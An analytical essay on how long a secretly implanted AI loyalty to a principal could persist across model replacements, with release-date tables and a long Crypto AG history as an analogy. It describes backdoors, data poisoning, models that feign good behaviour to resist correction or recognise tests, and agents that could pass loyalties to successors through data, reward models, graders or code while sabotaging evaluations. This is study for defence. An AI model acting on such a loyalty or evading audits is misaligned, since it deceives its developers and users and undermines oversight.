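# Model replacement and how long an implanted AI loyalty could stay hidden

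## What a secret loyalty is and why replacement matters

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone gives an AI model so that it will serve one particular actor, whom researchers call the principal. The principal could be a government, a company or a single executive. How much a loyalty matters depends on what people let the model do. A chatbot that slants a few answers is a nuisance, but a model that writes much of a country's software, or helps to train the next model, could help its principal greatly without anyone else noticing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an earlier study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, listed hard-to-detect secret loyalties among its main risk factors.

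It is less clear how long such a loyalty could last. Governments bought rigged cipher machines from the Swiss firm Crypto AG for about five decades, but AI developers replace their leading models within months.

Kwon and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

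These conditions exclude some similar cases. If a company's published model specification (the document that describes how its models should behave) says that its assistant will favour the company's own products, the assistant's loyalty is not secret. If a model becomes fond of a politician because of its training text, no attacker inserted that preference. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* separates the origin of a hidden motivation (an attacker inserted it, or it arose by accident in training) from its content (loyalty to a principal, or something else), and only an inserted loyalty counts here.

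A hidden weakness that helps anyone who knows about it has no principal, so it is not a loyalty either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a real example in *AI Integrity*. In 2025, a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. This was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone who knows of it can trigger, but it served no one in particular.

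Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty activates, from a single trigger the attacker fixed in advance to any conversation in which the model sees a chance to act on it. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from one prescribed act to whatever the model judges most useful to its principal.

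An example at the narrow end of both dimensions is a coding assistant that inserts one specific security flaw whenever a certain code word appears in a file. The attacker chooses both beforehand, and the model needs no information about whom the flaw benefits. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* puts ordinary backdoors in the same two-dimensional space. For the broad end, Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, gives the example of a model that always works to advance person X's interests, without needing a password, and tries to spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems.

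Many cases would fall in between. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee imagines an attacker working for Kim Jong Un who leaves a model helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but has it nudge users towards North Korea's framing when they bring up the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions.

A loyalty's position on these dimensions affects how hard it is to implant, and therefore to implant again. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a general goal probably takes much more data, because the model has to apply it in situations that no training example covered. A commenter on that essay disagreed,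 arguing that a large model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert sympathiser would behave, so training would only have to attach a cue to that knowledge. The essay's author agreed that the model has this knowledge but maintained that the hard part is getting it to pursue the party's interests consistently. Neither had an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

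As of early December 2026, no deliberately implanted loyalty had been publicly confirmed in a deployed frontier model. The nearest public case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, Grok looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions, behaviour that xAI called unintended. Researchers have deliberately implanted loyalties in the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small and mid-sized models to give unsafe help to a chosen principal under private conditions, and never deployed them.

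The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no secret loyalty exists, since one that worked as planned would leave no public trace. A better reason to doubt that a broad loyalty is already in use is that in June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, although they considered simple backdoors feasible. That judgement may not hold for long. By November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) described models that increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour in response, in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

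### How developers make and replace a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It starts as an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that encode nothing useful. During pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict each next word in huge quantities of text, and each error shifts the weights slightly. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant.

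Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for results they want, such as writing a reply that human raters like or winning a game. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian news report that relays Fortune's reporting, most of the progress between model generations at first came from pre-training on more human text. Laboratories moved more of their effort to post-training as the returns fell and fresh text became scarce.

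The developer then releases the model in its own products or through an interface that other companies build on. The model's service life is the time from its release to its withdrawal from a given product or interface. Its replacement may be an update, which is a new release built on the old base, or a new generation, which is built on a newly trained base.

These events differ greatly for an attacker. Poisoned text in pre-training data can affect every release the developer makes from that base, unless post-training removes its effect. Tampering during post-training affects only the releases that build on that work. A newly trained base does not inherit the old one's weights, so it can have a loyalty only if something introduces one.

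Even within one model generation, later training could remove a loyalty. Banerjee gives the example of a one-year training run in which an attacker inserts a loyalty in month nine. The legitimate training in months ten to twelve might train it out, so the attacker would also have to make the model resist changes to its loyalty, for instance by feigning good behaviour when it suspects that someone is trying to remove it. The attacker can't easily avoid this problem by waiting until the end of training, because frontier models don't really have one. Developers release them in stages and keep adjusting them while they are in use.

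Two common practices connect one model to the next even when the models share no weights. One is distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. They use it to move abilities from a large, expensive model into a smaller, cheaper one.

Synthetic data is training data written by a model. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now generate and filter pre-training data at frontier companies and supply the reward signal in post-training.

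### The argument from replacement

A rigged product, such as a cipher machine in an embassy, can serve its hidden owners for a long time because it keeps working as designed until someone removes it. Software can be just as durable. Dual_EC, a random-number generator that cryptographers suspected of hiding a backdoor, stayed in use for years.

Frontier models are replaced quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, though outsiders could not use Carbon yet. That is an extreme case, but a compromised model that is the best available this spring may be a cheap second choice by autumn and withdrawn the year after.

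An attacker who wants influence for longer than one model lasts must get the loyalty into the next one. The attacker can tamper again, which is called reinsertion, or rely on carry-forward, where the loyalty passes from the old model to the new one through shared weights, training data or the work of AI researchers. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this step is almost unavoidable, because the model an attacker compromises today will probably not be the one in service when the stakes are highest. The exception is an AI system that is already extremely capable and highly autonomous, which could act decisively for its principal without a successor, but the author expects attackers to strike well before models reach that level.

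Both routes run through the development process, where the attacker is easier to detect. In ordinary use, a loyal model can favour its principal in too many small ways for any monitor to list in advance. But to influence its successor, it has to change the successor's training data, design or weights, or the instructions and rewards that shape the successor's behaviour, all of which a developer can monitor.

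A new model also gets a new inspection. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) repeats the assessment for Claude Mythos Preview and also covers the monitoring of that model's training data.

Auditors looking for a loyalty also have some idea of whom it might serve. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training systems adds another 500 to 2,000. He also points out that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. If a company catches a researcher planting a loyalty, the researcher loses access and may face prosecution, but a state with skilled hackers is much harder to shut out.

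By this reasoning, fast replacement is bad for the attacker, because getting the loyalty into each new model takes more work and adds another chance of failure or exposure.

I don't count the inspections as ten independent chances, however, and neither should a developer.

Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If an audit misses a loyalty because it uses the wrong kind of test, it will probably miss the loyalty in the next model too. Ten such audits would then be little more likely to find it than one.

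The argument also assumes that the attacker must return, and automation could remove that need. Banerjee writes that once an AI system can train its successors by itself, a loyal one could pass on its loyalty indefinitely with no further help from the attacker. If that happened, rapid replacement would spread the loyalty instead of interrupting it. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems have this ability, which may not be far off. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. They warn that a misaligned agent in such a position could plant backdoors in its successors and sabotage the evaluations meant to catch them, though they did not observe this happening.

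### Three lengths of time

"How long could it stay hidden?" runs together three questions that can have quite different answers.

Even if people use a single compromised model for only a short time, that may be enough for the principal. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case from late 2028, in which Chinese operatives poison an American coding agent through public code repositories. The developer discovers the compromise nine months after the attack on American infrastructure. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, so every system updated in the meantime is suspect. Withdrawing the agent doesn't remove the flaws it left in the systems of banks and government agencies.

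A loyalty can also last across successive models, for much longer than any one of them is in service, and it need not be present in every one. An attacker with access to the training data might fail with one generation and succeed with the next. But if the loyalty depends on each model passing it to its successor, it could end as soon as one model fails to inherit it.

The time until somebody discovers a loyalty can differ from the time it serves its principal. If the developer withdraws a model after six months and no one ever detects its loyalty, the loyalty stays secret permanently, though it served its principal for only half a year. Conversely, investigators might expose a loyalty in one model while a successor keeps the same loyalty unnoticed.

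Replacement almost by definition shortens the time a compromised model is in use. Whether it also ends the loyalty depends on what passes from one model to the next. Replacement could make the loyalty more or less likely to be discovered, because a new release prompts a new audit but also gives the developer less reason to examine the model it has just retired.

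## How often frontier models are replaced, and what carries over

A frontier model usually loses its lead long before people stop using it. In a table published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Developers keep offering a model for many months after that, sometimes for more than two years. The seven-week figure doesn't measure how often a developer replaces its own model, since a rival may take the lead first.

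How long a compromised model stays useful depends on what its principal wants. Breaking into a well-defended network may require the best model available, so a principal with that goal would find the model most useful in the few weeks before a better one is released. A principal who wants to spread flawed code or slanted advice to as many organisations as possible cares more about how long the model stays in use. Last year's model can still put a security flaw into a bank's software if the bank's programmers still use it.

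GPT-5.5 shows how far these periods can differ. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, on 23 April 2026, and released a successor, GPT-5.6, 77 days later. The company withdrew GPT-5.5 from both products on 14 October, as planned, 174 days after its release. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, lists the retirement notice under that date, and by late November the oldest model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* was GPT-5.6.

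The withdrawal did not cover the API, the interface that other companies build on. As of 18 November, 209 days after the release, OpenAI had not set an API shutdown date for the standard GPT-5.5.

### Release and retirement dates

The table below gives dates for OpenAI's GPT-5 line and Anthropic's Claude Opus line. The dates of ChatGPT retirements up to March 2026 come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic's retirement dates come from its *Model deprecations* and apply to its API and the other platforms it runs itself.

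| Model | Released | Product | Retirement | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | ChatGPT | 13 Feb 2026 | 190 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI API | 11 Dec 2026 (scheduled) | 491 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | ChatGPT | 11 Mar 2026 | 119 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | OpenAI API | 1 Apr 2027 (scheduled) | 504 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | 14 Oct 2026 | 174 days |
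| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | 23 Dec 2026 (planned) | 167 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic API | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic API | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic API | 22 Jan 2027 (scheduled) | 424 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | Anthropic API | Not before 22 Sep 2027 | At least 365 days |

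These models lasted four to six months in ChatGPT and a year or more in an API. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Models last longer in an API because a customer names a particular model in its software and keeps receiving that model until it changes the name or the developer shuts the model down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and Anthropic promises 60 days. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons, which would presumably include the discovery of a secret loyalty.

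Even within a single product, a model's retirement date can depend on how someone signs in. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex at the end of August for people using a ChatGPT account, while people using an API key would keep access.

Most users move on from a model before it is withdrawn, so a long service life can overstate its influence. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would withdraw o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it described them as older models with limited usage. By then, a loyalty in either model would have been reaching few ChatGPT users, though it might still have mattered if one of them was important to the principal.

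New releases come much faster than retirements. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper companion to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. But GPT-6 Sol still ran the default chat setting for most paying ChatGPT users in late November, because OpenAI had put GPT-6.1 Sol into its Work and Codex products but not into ordinary chat.

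Anthropic has released a new Opus model every 42 to 73 days since November 2025. In early December 2026, customers could still use six of them: Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. An attacker who had compromised Opus 4.6 would have kept access to every customer who chose to stay with it, even after four newer models came out. Counting releases therefore overstates how often an attacker loses a compromised model.

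### A new name is not always a new base

Some releases give an existing model a new name. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it told users that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer, and referred them to o3's system card for the safety details. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI also based Codex-1, a coding model from May 2025, on o3. A loyalty in o3 could therefore have reached users under three names. Since OpenAI didn't publish a new safety report for o3-pro, a new release can't be assumed to prompt a fresh inspection.

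Developers also change a model without renaming it. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in ChatGPT more focused (OpenAI, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*). It also pointed the API model name "chat-latest" to new versions in June, August and October. Developers can also reverse an update. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a new version of its small model o4-mini and withdrew it less than a week later, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. A rollback like this would remove a loyalty introduced in the update but restore any loyalty already in the older version.

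How often the developer trains a new base model matters most to an attacker who poisons pre-training. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI does this much less often than it releases new versions. If the headline is right, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 all came from older bases that OpenAI had trained further or only partly retrained. One successful poisoning of a shared base could then have affected five releases over more than eight months. GPT-5.1 stays in the API until April 2027, so an affected release could still be in service almost 20 months after GPT-5 first appeared.

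That is an upper estimate of what one poisoning could have achieved. The Next Web gives no source for its claim, and the claim does not establish that all five releases shared one base. OpenAI's own descriptions are consistent with several kinds of inheritance. The company wrote that GPT-5.4 incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did not explain whether it had continued from the same weights, reused the training data or distilled one model into the other. Its changelog describes a voice model, GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, as distilled but does not name the teacher model.

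A developer can also reuse the base of a model it never releases. According to press reports in autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but intended to train its base further. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November but did not identify its base in the release notes. If a developer shelves a release but keeps the base, an attacker who has poisoned that base is set back a few months but still has a way into later models.

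The names of Claude models don't make their lineage any clearer. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 within about six months, but the shared 4 doesn't establish that they share a base model, because a version number is a choice about how to present a product. The company's deprecation page lists each model's dates and recommended replacement, but not its parent. Outsiders can't tell from these records whether an attacker would have had to poison one base model or four to keep a loyalty in the Opus line.

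### What a new base leaves in place

Training a new base model replaces the weights, but a developer can reuse the datasets, scoring systems, code and AI research agents that went into the old model. Frontier companies publish little about how much they reuse, so the routes below are possibilities, and no developer has reported a loyalty spreading through any of them.

While a base model remains in use, its weights are the most direct route for a loyalty to carry over between releases, because an attacker who has poisoned the base does not need to tamper with each release separately.

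A developer can reuse its datasets when it trains a new base model, and it has good reason to, because collecting, licensing and cleaning text is expensive. A poisoned document in a reused dataset would reach the new base model just as it reached the old one. The old model might also add to the data. OpenAI lists information that users provide or generate among the sources of GPT-5.5's training data. If that includes conversations with earlier models, a loyal model's answers could become part of its successor's training data.

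A reward model scores another model's answers during post-training. Developers typically train it on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use it in place of human raters, who could never read millions of answers. If an attacker altered it to give slightly higher scores to answers that favour one politician, any assistant that learned from those scores would be rewarded for the same bias, even if its own base model had not been compromised. The loyalty passed on this way could be fairly broad, because a reward model scores answers on every subject. But the reward model would have to recognise what helps the politician in each case, and a bias large enough to have much effect might also be noticeable in the scores.

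Graders usually do a narrower job. They check whether work meets a set standard, for example by running tests on a program or having a model mark an answer against a list of criteria. An attacker could tamper with a grader so that it gives full marks to code with a certain security flaw. New models might then learn to write that flaw, which would be closer to an ordinary backdoor than to a broad loyalty.

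Training code controls what enters a training run, so a few altered lines could add poisoned examples to every run or exempt some files from filtering. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to combine its Codex and GPT-5 training stacks, the systems it uses to train each line. Combining them avoids duplicate work, but it could also carry tampering from either stack into the combined one. An attacker is more likely to be caught tampering with code than with weights, because engineers can read code and look up who changed each line.

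AI research agents could adapt when the other routes fail. Poisoned documents stop working if the developer improves its filters, and altered code may disappear when somebody rewrites the program. A loyal agent helping to build the next model could notice the change and try another route through the data, graders or code. Its chance of success would depend on how much of the work the company had delegated to agents and how closely people checked it.

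### Deployments that last longer

The dates in the table describe ordinary use of the main products. Many organisations keep using a model for longer, often because they have tested their software with one version and don't want its behaviour to change.

OpenAI lets API customers pin their software to a dated version of a model. The version of GPT-4o mini dated 18 July 2024 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, about two and a half years later. Two 2024 versions of the larger GPT-4o will shut down on the same day, eleven months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once before, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it because some paying users preferred it and wanted more time (OpenAI, 2026). A model that people like may therefore stay in service longer than its developer intended, though an attacker can't count on this.

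Companies that resell access to models add their own delays to replacement. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, made GPT-5.3-Codex the default for business customers on 17 May 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *The Codex Model Sunset*), more than three weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Copilot's long-term support for the older model runs until 4 February 2027, a year after the model's release. If GPT-5.3-Codex had a loyalty that made it write flaws into code, it would have gained a large group of professional programmers as users when it was no longer at the frontier. Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, and on the part of Google Cloud that Google manages, follow the cloud companies' retirement schedules instead of Anthropic's.

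OpenAI also makes exceptions for particular groups. GPT-5.6 Sol will remain available after 23 December to approved security defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. Workspaces whose processing must stay in the United Arab Emirates keep GPT-5.6 Terra for now. Rosalind Discovery, a service for life scientists, stayed on GPT-5.5 after the general version left ChatGPT. Some API customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

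Governments may replace models even more slowly, though the public evidence is thin. The closest example in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* is an exemption from an October 2026 cutoff on creating custom chatbots, which are a product feature, not a model. It applies to workspaces that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Public retirement schedules don't show how long models stay in use on classified systems. Anthropic's dates, for instance, apply only to its own API and the commercial cloud services it manages. Moving a new model onto an isolated network and repeating the approval process takes work, so operators have a reason to do it less often. Such a network also has far fewer users who might notice odd behaviour, and none of them could post an example online.

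Retiring a model does not usually destroy it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its released models for the long term and hopes to make past ones publicly available again at some point. Investigators could then examine a retired model if they came to suspect it, but an undetected loyalty could also return if the model were re-released.

No retirement schedule applies to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. In August 2025, OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for organisations that want to run and customise a model on their own computers. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the model that picked up a backdoor from poisoned code repositories. A developer that discovers a loyalty in an open-weight model can warn people and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one and can't trace every model that others have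 built from it.

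## Crypto AG: a compromise that lasted five decades

Cipher machines also went out of date, though over years instead of months. Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer, sold mechanical machines in the 1950s, electronic ones by about 1970 and microprocessor-based ones from 1977. American intelligence, later in partnership with West Germany's, could read messages from many machines of each kind. The company's hidden owners kept this access through two changes of technology and a long run of customer complaints.

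Historians rely heavily on a leaked 96-page CIA history and the leaked recollections of officers from the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. *Cryptography and the Global South* (Dover and Aldrich) describes both as self-congratulatory. But the Germans compiled theirs partly to correct the American account, so the points on which the two agree are more credible. The CIA history stops in 1995, and historians know much less about the company's last two decades.

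### From a private understanding to a secret purchase

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born engineer who had settled in Sweden, made his fortune from a small field cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. After the war he began work on a better one, the CX-52, and American codebreakers feared they would be unable to break it. William Friedman, a leading US government cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's, proposed a deal in which Hagelin would sell his secure machines only to countries Washington approved and sell weaker ones to everyone else.

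The starting date is uncertain because nobody wrote the bargain down. Dover and Aldrich place it at a dinner in Washington in 1951, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, dates it to 1953. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history that draws on the leaked documents, reports that American officials rejected Friedman's terms twice, the second time in 1951, but Hagelin behaved as though they had accepted. Dobson's separate 2020 article, also titled *Operation Rubicon*, adds that the understanding gave the United States first refusal if Hagelin sold his company.

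The CIA put the arrangement in writing in November 1960. It paid Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. For the first few years, the arrangement mainly kept strong machines away from certain countries. That changed in 1965, when the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, began designing weak ciphers for Crypto AG to sell as improvements.

By the late 1960s Hagelin was in his seventies, and French and West German officials were offering to buy him out. The Americans insisted on excluding the French. In June 1970, the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in equal shares, for 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, according to Crypto Museum. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) gives the price as $5.75 million.

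The buyers concealed their ownership by using bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, and intermediaries who each knew only part of the arrangement. The Liechtenstein law firm that handled the paperwork did not know that the BND was involved, and the German trustee company that dealt with the law firm did not know about the CIA. If anyone became too curious, the German engineering company Siemens would pretend to be the owner, which was believable because Siemens already advised Crypto AG on its products.

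### How the owners read messages

A cipher machine turns a secret key, which the sender and receiver agree on in advance, into a long stream of characters that looks random. The sender's machine combines this stream with the message, and the receiver's machine, set to the same key, generates the same stream and removes it. An eavesdropper who can't predict the stream can't recover the message.

Crypto AG's weakened machines produced streams that were more predictable than customers believed. A careless operator of the original CX-52 could choose settings that made the stream repeat after a short time, so it was easy to break. The NSA's Peter Jenks designed a version, the CX-52M, whose stream took much longer to repeat, but its wheels moved in a pattern he knew how to exploit. Crypto AG advertised the CX-52M as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

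Suppose a machine appears to have 2^80 possible keys, but a hidden pattern in its design lets someone who knows it find the right key by testing only 2^40. A computer that tries a million keys a second would need about 38 billion years to test 2^80 keys and 13 days to test 2^40. Changing the key every morning doesn't help the customer, because the pattern comes from the machine.

The owners still had to intercept each message and do the computing needed to decrypt it, so a country without large computers would have gained little from knowing the design. Dover and Aldrich reject early press claims that the machines revealed their keys. Crypto Museum agrees, except for the CSE-280, a speech encryption device that hid the key in the signal that synchronised the two ends of a call.

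By 1977, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29% or less. Around 1980, it could read 96% of intercepted traffic from electronic machines whose design the Americans or Germans had influenced, but only about 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that had refused to cooperate. These are the agencies' own figures and may overstate the operation's success, but even a much smaller gap would have justified the purchase price.

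### New machines needed new weaknesses

The agencies designed new weaknesses as the technology changed, and they replaced several while the machines were still in customers' offices, so no single weakness lasted all five decades.

The move to electronics made Jenks's mechanical trick obsolete. Electronic machines used shift registers, rows of bits that move along one place at each step. The bit at the end drops out and joins the stream, and the machine fills the gap at the other end with a new bit calculated from some of the others. The NSA had to design a new circuit that its codebreakers could exploit but whose output looked random to customers. It delivered the first such design, for the H-460 machine, in March 1965.

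Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics and took years to build the machine. Crypto Museum dates the launch to 1970, while Dover and Aldrich date it to 1967. The Italian Army returned all of the first 82 units because they worked so badly. Siemens helped redesign the machine, and the company relaunched it in 1972. By 1976, Italy and Egypt had also found the weakness in its cipher. Crypto AG took the machines back and fitted each customer's with a different, stronger algorithm, which the NSA could still break with more computing power.

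The next range, the HC-500 series, ran its cipher as software on a Motorola microprocessor. Motorola built the electronics. The NSA supplied the algorithm and expected it to last at least 20 years, but it lasted about two. In February 1979, Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who had not been told who owned the company, worked out that anyone who knew 100 characters of a message's original text could break the cipher. Crypto AG had already sold more than 1,700 of the machines. The NSA quickly designed a replacement algorithm, and for one model an engineer had to solder three new memory chips onto each circuit board. Two years later the company changed the algorithm again.

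The table follows these ranges and three other products, using Crypto Museum's dates.

| Machine | Weak design supplied by | Who found a weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX-52M, mechanical, 1965 | NSA | None reported | None reported |
| H-460, electronic, 1970 | NSA | Italy and Egypt, by 1976 | Stronger but still readable algorithms |
| T-450, for teleprinters, 1969 | NSA | Egypt, 1978 | NSA replacement, still readable |
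| MCC-314, for bulk traffic, about 1967 | West German codebreakers | Austria and Yugoslavia, by 1974; Yugoslavia again, 1978 | Repairs by Crypto AG's own engineers |
| CSE-280, for speech | West German codebreakers | Syria, by 1976 | Secure repair by Crypto AG's research chief |
| HC-500 series, microprocessor, 1977 | NSA | Spörndli and the Argentine Navy, 1979 | NSA replacement, 1979; another readable algorithm, 1981 |

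In the cases where dates can be compared, a weak design lasted two to nine years before somebody noticed it. The agencies' access lasted far longer because they controlled what Crypto AG offered next. The BND passed its designs through Siemens, and the CIA used Motorola and a cover company called Intercom Associates. A customer who complained about a flaw was usually asking the people who had put it there to fix it. Dobson and colleagues note that the replacement machines were no more secure but usually calmed the customer.

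In the terms used for AI models, this was mostly reinsertion, but some old weaknesses lasted because customers kept using old machines. Around 1980, the NSA was still reading 82% of the traffic from Hagelin's original mechanical models.

Each repair left the agencies with a harder cipher to break, and by the late 1980s the NSA found it difficult to design weaknesses that academic cryptographers would not find. The method also depended on who was in charge. A former BND officer claimed that after his service left the partnership, the Americans changed some algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read the messages. The CIA maintained that it continued to share the intelligence, as it had promised.

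### Doubts inside the company

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew of the agencies' role at any one time. They included Sture Nyberg, the chief executive from 1970, and his successor Heinz Wagner, whom the NSA trained before he took over. Hagelin did not tell his son, who ran the company's sales in the Americas. In the State Department, only the Secretary of State was cleared to know how the operation worked.

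Many more employees could see that something was wrong. Engineers would design a strong algorithm, and managers would tell them to replace it with a weaker one from outside the company. The official explanation was that Siemens provided the weaker designs as a consultant. Dover and Aldrich think it would have been extraordinary if nobody else had guessed the truth.

Peter Frutiger, the head of research, caused the first serious crisis. He had repaired the MCC-314 in 1974, and in late 1976 the NSA learned that he had also made Syria's CSE-280 machines secure. An engineer whom Dover and Aldrich do not name, evidently Frutiger, had travelled to Damascus to do it. Syria was an important target, and the NSA could no longer read its traffic. Wagner dismissed Frutiger in March 1977. The NSA and the CIA opposed the dismissal because they thought he would be more dangerous as an angry former employee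 than as a difficult current one, and the NSA secretly tried to find him another job.

Frutiger gave a different account in a February 2020 interview. He claimed that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with the CIA and NSA, and had resigned because his conscience troubled him. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola offer some support, since they list him as present with CIA and NSA staff. If his account is right, he was a participant who changed his mind rather than a loyal engineer who discovered the secret by accident.

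Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner hired in early 1978, soon broke the HC-500 cipher and found weaknesses in other products. She then designed a machine, the HC-740, that the NSA could not read. By the time the agency had prepared a chip to weaken it, production was too far along to stop, and Crypto AG made 50 secure units. The owners accepted this because the buyers were banks, not governments. They were more concerned when Spörndli made the T-450 unbreakable in response to Egypt's complaints. After a fierce internal argument, the company sent Egypt the NSA's version instead.

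The agencies decided they needed someone in the research department who knew the secret. The first man they chose could not cope with suspicious colleagues and angry customers, began drinking heavily and lost his job after a traffic accident. His replacement was not much better. Around 1980, with help from Swedish intelligence, they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor. He reported directly to the chief executive and designed the new 1981 algorithm for the HC-500. As a respected academic, he could give his colleagues plausible technical reasons for changing their designs, although Crypto Museum calls this the most demanding part of his work.

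Widman was just as useful with customers. He admitted that the older ciphers were weak, said they predated him and offered his own instead. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina discovered that its enemies had read its messages and summoned him to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the leak must have come from their old analogue voice scramblers and that nobody had broken the HC-500 machines. They accepted this and kept buying from Crypto AG.

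### Bühler, the press and the German exit

Outsiders had been close to discovering the compromise for years. In 1982, the American journalist James Bamford published a book on the NSA that described part of Hagelin's bargain with Friedman, which he had pieced together from Friedman's papers. Crypto AG dismissed the story as rumour. Four years later, President Reagan justified an airstrike on Libya by revealing that the United States had intercepted Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. Libya was a Crypto AG customer, and the agencies expected the disclosure to do serious damage, but governments kept buying the machines.

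In March 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, on a visit to Tehran and held him for nine months. Bühler did not know who his employers really were. Dobson and colleagues write that Iran had begun to suspect the machines. According to Crypto Museum, however, the Iranians never raised the subject with the company. The CIA, it says, later concluded that they probably wanted to exchange Bühler for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested, so the arrest may not mean that a customer had discovered the compromise.

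It was still dangerous because of what Bühler did afterwards. The BND secretly paid his $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA contribute half. He returned in January 1993, convinced that Crypto AG had done too little for him, and the company dismissed him in March, again against the agencies' advice. He then spoke to former colleagues, including Frutiger, who had filed a complaint with the Swiss authorities about rigged equipment. The federal police questioned the board and examined machines but found no proof. In March 1994, Bühler appeared on Swiss and Austrian television and claimed, correctly but without being able to prove it, that the BND owned the company.

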